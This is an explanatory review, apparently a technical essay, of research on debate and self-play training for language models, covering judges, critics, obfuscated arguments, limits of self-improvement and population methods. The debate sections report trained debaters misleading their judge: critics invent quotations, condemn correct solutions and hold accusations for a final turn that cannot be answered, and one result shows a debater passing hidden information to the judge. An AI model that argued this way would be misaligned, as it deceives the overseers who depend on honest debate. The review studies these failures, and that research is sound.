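Kenton and colleagues ran another test that bears directly on whether lies are easier to expose than to defend. They froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it just had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Evidently it could recognise many errors but not persuade the judge of them. The judge may have been too hard to sway or its votes too noisy, and either would limit the reward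 for honest criticism.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

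The arguments got worse under the weakened judge. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver began to rebut it with accusations and capital letters. Training still rewarded correct solutions more than incorrect ones, so accuracy could rise while the quality of the debate fell.

Debate also overcame an instruction to give wrong final answers. The solver's accuracy started low, but it eventually stopped following the instruction and reached a similar peak. This is a mild test because the solver was prompted to deceive, so there was no trained deception to undo.

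### Could stable win rates hide a cycle?

In debate, as in other self-play, a steady win rate does not show whether the players are still changing. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, matching each solver and critic checkpoint with opponents saved 5 per cent of the training run earlier and later.

Solvers from later in training won more often against a fixed critic, up to about 40 per cent of the way through. Critics improved against a fixed solver for roughly the first 25 per cent of training. After that neither role showed a consistent trend, and accuracy levelled off at the same point. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, which is consistent with the very weak cyclic payoffs among argument styles in *Debate to Deceive*.

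This test is better than SPIRAL's comparison with a single earlier version because it varies each player separately. In a steady cycle, each new version would keep gaining on the opponent just before it, but the later checkpoints do not show this pattern. The test could still miss a slow cycle if neighbouring checkpoints differed too little to measure. Matches between distant checkpoints would help rule that out.

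Cross-play within one run also cannot measure exploitability, as KataGo's arms race showed. Measuring it would require training a new critic to win against correct solutions while the solver and judge stay frozen. The runs without word limits suggest that such a critic could do very well if it could write at length.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on open models, in which debate training raised accuracy but also worsened exploitation of the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, the solver's final accuracy was between the accuracies reached by a baseline without a critic and by training on true answers. In the four-turn version, however, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because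 it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the four-turn version, it would first agree that a solution was correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. A stronger judge was swayed in the same direction, but more slowly.

The two results are compatible, because a solver can still learn from a judge who rejects too many solutions, both correct and wrong. Suppose that harsh critiques lower the acceptance rate of correct solutions from 80 to 30 per cent, and that of wrong ones from 40 to 10 per cent. Correct solutions still earn more on average, so training still favours them, although their advantage has halved from 40 percentage points to 20. If the critic wins almost every debate, nearly all solutions earn the same reward and the solver has little to learn from. That may be why accuracy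 collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

Differences in setup could explain why only one of the judges held up. Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems it was given, so the researchers limited its output to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems, a more capable judge and a model with much more room to improve. Kenton and colleagues emphasise these differences, but the length allowed for the critic's output may matter as much, since 768 tokens is several times DeepMind's longest word limit. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the published curves for the open models come from a single random seed.

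### When does a critic help?

Training runs are expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment used selection as a substitute in 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. Picking the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions imitates the pressure of training. If r is a solution's rank among N, counted from the worst, then

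probability of selection = (r ÷ N)^n − ((r − 1) ÷ N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when n = 1 and about an 18 per cent chance when n = 10. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, selects the critiques that most damage the solution.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic countered this, both there and on formal proofs in Lean. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Selecting the most damaging critiques did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

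This seems to conflict with the results of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. They concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. One possible explanation is that selection only chooses among critiques a model already writes, whereas training can make a rare trick common across all problems. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against selection but not against training. The selection experiment also used only 28 problems in its main analysis, and its critics could not reason privately to check an objection before raising it.

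Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's role in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, again without training. A solver wrote a solution, and a critic from the same model decided whether to agree with it. The judge could see the whole problem. The scores below come from an update with added mathematics tasks, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They are macro-F1 scores, which average how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, and a perfect score is 1.

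| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solver argues alone | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
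| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, because the judge did better than when the solver argued alone. Against the harder baseline of a judge who saw only the solution, debate clearly helped in four of the five, all with the more capable pairs. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when nobody argued. A single critique was about as useful as a full debate in every pairing.

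In the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Where debate helped, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, and Elasky and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

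Even a successful judge may be relying on the critic more than checking it. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain part of the difference, since critics make more mistakes on them. But a judge that follows the critic this closely would be easy to mislead once training rewarded the critic for winning. One commenter on the study objected that a critic that is free to agree is closer to a grading assistant than to an opponent. The results therefore show what honest criticism can add, but they don't test whether it stays honest under training.

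### Errors that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can tell which half Alice miscounted. He loses that ability when Alice uses an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither player can find the false one, even if both know there must be one. If one of 100 subclaims is false and Bob has to guess which, he loses 99 times in 100, although he is right that the argument fails. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit Beth Barnes with describing this problem in 2020 and note that it arose naturally in her experiments.

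Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of attacking one. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99 per cent. Together, these estimates cast doubt on the conclusion, because if the subclaims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 37 per cent. The burden of finding a specific error then moves from Bob to Alice, who can't point to a clearly wrong estimate because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

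The same rules can defeat a true argument. If all 100 subclaims are true, each of Bob's estimates is only one point too low, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly affect the conclusion. (The 2026 revision corrects an error in the proof's earlier definition of stability.) Even without stability, an honest estimator can defeat a false argument on average, using about as much computation as the prover. If a claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it whether it is true or false.

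Even if the judge reached the correct verdict, the debaters could still choose among several winning arguments. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that a debater could use this choice to convey unrelated information to the judge without reducing its chance of winning.

### A training run that hardly trained

The guarantees for prover–estimator debate apply to the best available strategies, which training may never reach. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both roles on questions about long reading passages. The prover and estimator began as separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims by majority vote. For up to 100 iterations, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match its probabilities to those verdicts, and updated the prover only once every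 five iterations.

Neither role improved much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate after training with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near one half, and the subclaims drifted away from the question they were meant to settle, leaving the judge with almost no information.

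Guan and Hou's conclusion that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, and not from scale, is too strong for their measurements. Training barely changed the prover, whose distance from its starting point stayed almost flat. At most 20 prover updates on a very small model cannot show where longer training would lead. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed, but the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations.

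The unreliable verdicts on the final subclaims may also have kept the agents from learning. The paper's abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed during training, so it had little opportunity to learn such exploits. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the likely causes. They did not build any arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment does not test whether the new rules protect against obfuscation.

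## Do the gains from self-play run out?

Accuracy in self-play often rises for a few rounds, levels off and then falls, as it did in R-Zero. Invalid tasks and wrong answer keys account for some of these declines, and better methods can reduce both. A plateau could also reflect a limit on what any model can learn from its own output. Most of the evidence points to defects in particular methods, although self-play cannot supply facts that were absent from the model's training data.

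### More reliable or more capable?

A model's accuracy can rise even if it learns to solve no new problems. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 95 and 0 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 47.5 per cent, but average pass@100 falls from about 93 to 50 per cent because the trained model never solves the second problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pattern pass@k inversion and describes it in ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Conversely, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a model's range has grown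 if, after training, it solves problems that the base model misses in the same large number of attempts.

Chae and colleagues applied this test to Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using programming and competition mathematics. The self-play models did better at small k and the base models did better at large k, which suggests that self-play mainly made existing abilities more reliable. The difference at large k was not statistically significant, so the results show no clear loss of range and no sign of a gain. They suggest that self-play preserves more of the base model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning does, perhaps because the proposer keeps varying the tasks. The curves do not test this directly, because they don't include a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

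Policy entropy fell during self-play, at different rates in the two models. It stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter run with a frozen proposer, probably because training both roles puts more pressure on the same parameters. The proposer's entropy also remained above the solver's. Meanwhile, the tasks became harder, with later tasks showing lower pass rates in a sample of 800 deduction tasks from different stages of the 7-billion-parameter run. The solver's outputs therefore narrowed even though the proposer was still producing difficult tasks.

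Chae and colleagues also compared Absolute Zero with public models trained from the same base, either by reinforcement learning on fixed problems or by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates worked answers. Self-play left about 45.7 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's parameters unchanged, which was less than reinforcement learning on fixed problems did but more than supervised fine-tuning did. This measures how widely training altered the model, but not whether it added any ability.

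### Is the base model a ceiling?

Chae and colleagues argue mathematically that Absolute Zero cannot go beyond its base model. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by a weight that depends on its reward, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. If the base model gives zero probability to every correct answer to a problem, a model trained this way will never solve it.

In practice, a language model gives nearly every possible answer some tiny probability. A second version of the argument therefore applies to all answers with probability below a small threshold, and bounds how much their combined probability can grow in one update. But small increases compound, so a combined probability of one in a million that grew by 10 per cent per update would pass one half after about 140 updates.

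In practice, training can reward a correct answer only after the solver produces one, and a one-in-a-million answer will almost never turn up. Practice on other problems can help, because a network uses the same parameters for all of them. The argument treats each problem separately, so it leaves this out. In the 200-round Lean run, self-play proved some targets that reinforcement learning on the targets alone never did, which suggests that well-chosen intermediate problems can expand the range of problems a solver can solve. Chae and colleagues also list ways around the limit they describe, including deliberate exploration, data from another source, and a larger model or one with tools.

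### When a round adds nothing new

Another argument for a limit comes from information theory. The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to self-play. Let P be the model's parameters, X the ability it is trying to acquire, and I(P; X) the information that the parameters carry about that ability. Then

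I(P after the round; X) ≤ I(P before the round; X)

The inequality holds only if all the tasks, answers and marks come from the model itself or from random sampling. Outside data or true answer keys break this assumption, so the inequality covers R-Zero's training loop but not one that checks answers with Python or Lean. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar argument and gives an example of a judge that trained repeatedly on its own output and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the work it was judging had not changed.

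The inequality does not predict when progress will stop. For that, Wang and colleagues propose a measure called learnable information gain. After each round, they fit a small language model, Pythia-160M, to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly this small model predicts the text of the same round and of the next one, using the average negative log-probability per token:

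gain = prediction cost of the new round − prediction cost of the previous round

If the small model's loss is 1.20 on the new round and 1.05 on the previous round, the gain is 0.15. When the small model fits the previous round exactly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, a measure of how much their distributions differ, plus the change in entropy. The gain is zero if the two rounds have the same distribution, and it can be negative if the new outputs are less varied.

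Wang and colleagues predict that accuracy will rise while the gain is positive and level off as the gain approaches zero. If training continues after that, they expect accuracy to fall, because the model is practising outputs it already tends to produce. Their rule is to stop training when the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

The prediction was tested on six methods, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, each run for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. In all six, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table compares ways of choosing which version of the model to keep.

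| Version kept | Average accuracy on MATH, six methods |
|---|---|
| Last round | 39.01% |
| Chosen by information gain | 46.32% |
| Chosen by accuracy on held-out problems | 47.01% |
| Best version in hindsight | 47.15% |

Held-out problems worked slightly better, but unlike the information gain, they require known answers. The warning also came one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B and on a programming task. When the run switched from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds after the peak unless Wang and colleagues refitted the small model to the new task.

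One of the six methods was a plain loop that did not select tasks. It peaked in round 4, and by round 15 its pass@1 had fallen from 43.0 to 28.9 per cent and its pass@8 from 75.4 to 55.6 per cent. The average number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.64 to 1.41. The model was therefore losing ability as well as producing less varied solutions. The loop checked its answers against true ones, so the data processing inequality cannot explain the decline. The lack of task selection is a plausible cause, since Pu and colleagues also saw coding runs with true answers collapse when nothing filtered the tasks.

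One weakness of the measure is that it detects novelty whether or not the new material is learnable. A round of random text would score highly because it is hard to predict. A falling gain may also be an early symptom of decline without being its cause.

A further experiment shows that the model could still learn after the gain had run out. Wang and colleagues stopped their own version of the loop and added problems from public collections, without the answers. Although the model still made its own answer keys, the new questions were enough to raise its average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.55 to 55.67. Similarly, *SPADE* (2026) reports that PasoDoble, a 2025 proposer–solver system that draws on a knowledge base of pretraining material, kept improving beyond R-Zero's plateau.

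### Computation can make information usable

The data processing inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so by this measure AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play from the rules alone, gained no information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure misses what matters to a real learner, which cannot work out all the consequences of the rules. Computation can turn those consequences into examples from which the learner can learn patterns.

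Their measure of such patterns is epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that program. The part it fails to predict counts as randomness for a learner with that much time. A rough estimate comes from a training run:

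epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when first seen − loss under the final model)

Random text scores close to zero because the loss never falls, and trivial text scores low because the loss falls almost at once.

Finzi and colleagues illustrated this with cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and kept improving under rule 54 as computation increased. The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced a large amount of learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues also proved that a deterministic program can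 increase apparent randomness, but the proof does not cover learnable structure, for which their evidence here is experimental.

Self-play can therefore improve a model without new data, but it may also produce tasks that, like the output of rule 15 or rule 30, have little structure to learn. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* estimated the epiplexity of tasks from a loop like Absolute Zero's and found that it fluctuated sharply over the rounds instead of rising. The paper argues that lasting progress needs tasks with increasing learnable structure, models with growing capacity, and a proposer that seeks outside information. Its experiments were small, and it acknowledges that epiplexity is not yet widely validated and that learnable structure may be irrelevant to the task. The estimate also depends on the learner, since it rose and then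 fell for the same tasks as the solver got larger.

However, more computation does not correct a false answer key. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a self-improving system needs a channel through which its current model "can be proved wrong". Python and Lean provide such a channel for the claims they can check, but R-Zero's majority vote does not.

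### Self-play from random weights

The clearest evidence against a general limit comes from *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), in which two small networks start from random weights. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. The other, the learner, trains to predict each next byte of the programs' output. The target is always the program's real output, so the learner never trains on wrong answers.

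To set the generator's reward, Cowsik and colleagues compute how a new sequence would change the learner's parameters and compare that with how the parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is higher when the two directions line up more closely and when the change is larger. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because a program can make its output unpredictable by adding random bytes. Under this reward, random sequences should push the parameters in unrelated directions, and sequences the learner has mastered produce almost no change. CompassPlay also compares directions, but it needs reference solutions.

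Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, audio and other natural data that it had never trained on. Its loss fell predictably with the amount of computation C:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the loss at which training would eventually level off, and α determines how fast the loss approaches it. For self-play, α on web text was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining gap between the loss and E. Earlier studies that trained on real text found values of 0.048 to 0.099. Despite its higher α, self-play should level off at a higher loss, because no amount of self-generated data contains the names, events and other facts that help predict real text.

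The loss fell much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random distribution. Data from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. The generator also kept improving. Cowsik and colleagues trained fresh 1-million-parameter learners on programs collected up to different points in the run. Programs from the later collections had higher epiplexity and led to better predictions on natural data, the opposite of the drift in R-Zero's tasks.

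This shows that self-play can create transferable structure from computation, but it is weak evidence of how far self-play can improve the reasoning of a model already trained on vast amounts of text, because a model that starts from random weights has much more to learn. The closest tests to reasoning were simple tasks with examples in the prompt, such as reversing a string, on which the learner scored nearly 100 per cent. None of the tests used mathematical or programming problems. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Qwen3-4B. Cowsik and colleagues also used the loss on web text and DNA to choose training settings, so natural data had a small indirect influence.

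### Short runs and small models

Most reports of collapse in proposer–solver training come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many cover only three to fifteen rounds. Rounds also vary in length. R-Zero's three original rounds contain only 45 solver updates in total, so a decline by the fifth round is very early compared with other reinforcement learning runs, which make hundreds of updates. It is hard to explain such an early decline by saying the model has learned all it can from itself, particularly when changing the tasks or the reward postpones it.

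Short runs are weak evidence that a repaired method will keep working. R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds in its original experiment, but in Wang and colleagues' longer runs it peaked at round 8 and then declined. Even the 200-round Lean run has an estimated ceiling of about two-thirds of its targets. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters, so a plateau in a small model may not show where a larger one would stop improving.

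## What do population methods fix, and what do they leave?

Population methods train a model against a pool of different or past models instead of a single current copy. In games, this reduces cycling and exposes weaknesses that ordinary self-play misses. For language models, the benefit depends on the type of failure. Models that make different mistakes can correct one another, but adding models does not by itself fix a flawed problem or a judge that rewards persuasion.

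### From fictitious play to response oracles

Fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, dates from 1951. Each new agent is a best response to the average of all earlier agents. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent plays rock, the second plays paper. The third faces an even mix of rock and paper. Against that mix, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third agent plays paper again, whereas ordinary self-play would have moved on to scissors. If every tie goes to the new move, the next three agents play scissors, the three after them play rock, and the three after those play paper.

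Of these twelve agents, four play rock, five play paper and three play scissors. No reply earns more than 1/12 per game on average against an agent drawn at random from the group. But each agent still plays a single move and loses every game to the move that beats it, so only the mix is hard to exploit.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea in a method called policy-space response oracles. A policy is a complete way of playing, usually a trained network. The method repeats four steps:

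1. Play the policies in the set against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of drawing each policy as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy, the oracle, to do as well as possible against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

If the meta-strategy is the Nash equilibrium of the table, a run on rock-paper-scissors that starts from rock alone takes three rounds:

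| Round | Policies in the set | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability of that equilibrium | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | 0 | No reply gains anything |

Ordinary self-play finds the same three policies in the same order, then goes back to rock. The oracle method keeps all three and computes the even mix from their results. It also finds the equilibrium when rock's win over scissors counts double, but a simple average over the cycle does not.

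Other methods differ only in the meta-strategy. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives ordinary best-response self-play, and putting equal weight on every past policy gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the equilibrium version may have to find every strategy in the game, as it does here, although there is evidence that many games need only a few. They also warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may play badly in situations those opponents never create. To address this, they give every policy in the set some minimum chance of being the opponent.

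### The AlphaStar league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted fictitious play to a video game with three playable races. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no earlier AI had reached the highest league of a major esport while playing the full game. The training league had twelve learning agents of three kinds:

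- *Main agents*, one per race, are the ones meant for use. They play past members of the whole league, meeting those that often beat them more frequently, and sometimes play a current main agent.
- *Main exploiters*, also one per race, play only the current main agents and search for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters*, two per race, play past members of the whole league and search for weaknesses that its members share.

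All twelve agents started from a network trained on human games. Each occasionally added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The training program periodically reset the exploiters to the starting network. An exploiter could therefore specialise in one trick, much like the adversaries that beat KataGo, without being a good all-round player.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed in shorter runs with one map and one race. Elo measures playing strength. Relative population performance compares whole leagues, and a higher figure means a league is harder to exploit.

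| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

By the usual Elo formula, the gap between the first and last rows means the stronger agent would win about 84 per cent of games.

A second set of runs, with main agents only, compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from an equal mix of self-play and past opponents. But its worst win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mix. Pure self-play had caused a good deal of forgetting that Elo, measured against a fixed set of test agents, did not show. Two versions that trained only against past players avoided this forgetting but built skill much more slowly, reaching Elo ratings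 of 1,143 and 1,273.

Past opponents did not replace human examples either. Without any human data, the agent's Elo was only 149.

The full league produced agents rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The equilibrium mix of all its members gave most weight to recent ones, which suggests that training did not cycle. However, the human opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. The league's exploiters, like KataGo's adversaries, reveal only the weaknesses they could learn to exploit.

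### What the guarantees assume

Fictitious play and the equilibrium version of the oracle method converge in two-player zero-sum games. That result requires a fixed game, payoffs that measure what the designer cares about, and responses close to the best available. If training had failed to discover scissors in round 2, it would have found no reply that beat paper, and the method would have appeared to converge on always playing paper, which has an exploitability of 1.

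Text games like those in SPIRAL come closest to meeting these conditions. Their rules are fixed and a program determines the winner, so the main weakness is that reinforcement learning only approximates the best response. Debate before a frozen judge is also a fixed game, but its payoff is the judge's verdict, so a population could find the equilibrium and still produce debaters who are good at persuading the judge of false claims.

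R-Zero does not meet the first two conditions. Its answer keys come from the current solver's votes, so the same answer to the same question can earn 1 in one round and 0 in the next, and either reward may be wrong. Absolute Zero gets correct answers from Python, but its proposer and solver do not play a zero-sum game. Stable rewards would show only that the proposer was writing tasks of the rewarded difficulty, not that the solver had become accurate.

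The guarantees also apply to a mix of policies. Drawing a policy at random makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, where unpredictability helps, but it doesn't help someone who wants one correct answer to a mathematics problem. Language model versions of the idea therefore mostly use a population as a source of rewards that a single model cannot supply.

### Models that supply each other's answer keys

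*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models on problems from the MATH dataset without using the answers. Each model answers a problem 12 times. Model A's most common answer becomes the answer key for model B, and B's becomes the key for A. GRPO then updates each model separately. In the full version, Co-RL+, the two models come from different families, and one of them sees a rephrased version of each problem.

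The table gives averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The two smaller models trained together, as did the two larger ones.

| Model | Untrained | Own majority vote | Co-RL+ | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

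Co-RL+ scored slightly higher on average than training on true answers. This can happen because all the training problems were mathematics but four of the seven tests were not, so training on true answers doesn't necessarily give the highest possible average.

Two models take twice the computation of one, so as a control, Yang and colleagues trained both members of each pair separately on their own votes and combined their answers at test time. The Co-RL pairs did better by 2.0 to 3.1 points with the same number of answers per question. The cross-rewards also prevented a collapse. By the end of training, the larger Qwen and Llama models were both about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 than the versions trained on their own votes. However, the runs covered only two passes through the problems.

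A second model can correct the first only where their errors differ. Yang and colleagues measured this on 500 problems before any training. When the two models came from different families, exactly one was right on 29 to 33 per cent of the problems, compared with 19 to 25 per cent for two models from one family or two samples from one model. Identical wrong answers are more dangerous, because voting cannot detect them. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer on 5.2 per cent of problems, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 1.8 per cent. Pairing models from different families does not always reduce these shared errors, though. Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B, which come from different developers, gave the same wrong answer on 4.4 per cent of problems, as did two samples from Qwen2.5-3B.

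Lower agreement during training also correlated with larger gains, with a correlation of 0.88 across twelve runs covering four models and three levels of diversity. Each step up in diversity also changed the training set-up, so the correlation does not prove that disagreement itself caused the gains.

Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified case with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two models answer correctly at the start. Then

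both models end up right, if p_A + p_B > 1

both models end up wrong, if p_A + p_B < 1

A model trained on its own vote ends up right only if its probability of answering correctly starts above one half. If two paired models start at 0.7 and 0.4, the stronger one leads the weaker one to the right answer. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, although the first would have ended up right on its own. If both start below one half, pairing cannot correct either. Pairing extends the range of problems on which both models succeed, but the better model fails on some that it would have solved alone.

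A weaker partner can still help. Training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-3B raised the larger model's average score from 50.4 to 57.4 and the smaller model's from 42.1 to 47.8. When the smaller model served only as a teacher, the larger one reached 55.8. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2.

Yang and colleagues also tried rings of three models, in which each model's votes determined the next model's rewards. All five models in these runs improved, though one did no better than when trained on its own votes.

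### Pools that judge their own members

Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, used larger pools whose members judge one another. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice before the others respond. Here the first player is a selection program, the leader. A duel runs as follows:

1. The leader picks an instruction, and two models answer it.
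2. The other models score both answers from 1 to 10. Judges with a higher reputation, earned by winning earlier duels, count for more.
3. The leader becomes more likely to pick the instruction again if the answers scored neither too low nor near the maximum and differed by a suitable amount.

The models then train on the results, either by learning to prefer the winning answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) or by using the peer scores as rewards in GRPO. Each run had eight rounds of 64 duels. The table shows average scores over twelve benchmarks, with a maximum of 1. Sparta Alignment, the 2025 method that Hahn and colleagues extended, picks instructions at random and trains with DPO.

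| Pool | Sparta, DPO | Stackelberg, DPO | Stackelberg, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine specialised models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Eight models from academic projects | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
| Four general models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

The headline gain of up to 7.4 per cent comes from comparing the first and last columns, which differ in both training method and leader. When both conditions used DPO, choosing instructions adaptively helped in two pools and made almost no difference in the third. The baselines include other ways to train or combine the same pool, but none is a single model trained with the same total computation, so the results cannot show how much the population itself contributed.

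The study also includes a table of win rates between language models in training, which is rare. On mathematics, the eight academic models beat each other in 10 to 60 per cent of duels, and about 41 per cent of all duels were draws. Hahn and colleagues conclude that no model dominated. With so many draws, though, a model that wins 60 per cent of its duels against another may lose hardly any. Even if no model dominated, that would not be evidence of a cycle, and Hahn and colleagues did not split the results into transitive and cyclic parts.

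Larger pools were not clearly better. On MATH, a single model scored 0.857, and pools of four, six and eight models scored 0.875, 0.880 and 0.865, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. Scores also varied little with the choice of opponents. The default, which moves from mismatched to evenly matched opponents, scored 0.865, and the reverse order scored 0.878. Always choosing the opponent closest in reputation scored 0.875, and always choosing the most distant scored 0.861. The default ran for eight rounds and the other three for only two, so its score is not comparable with theirs.

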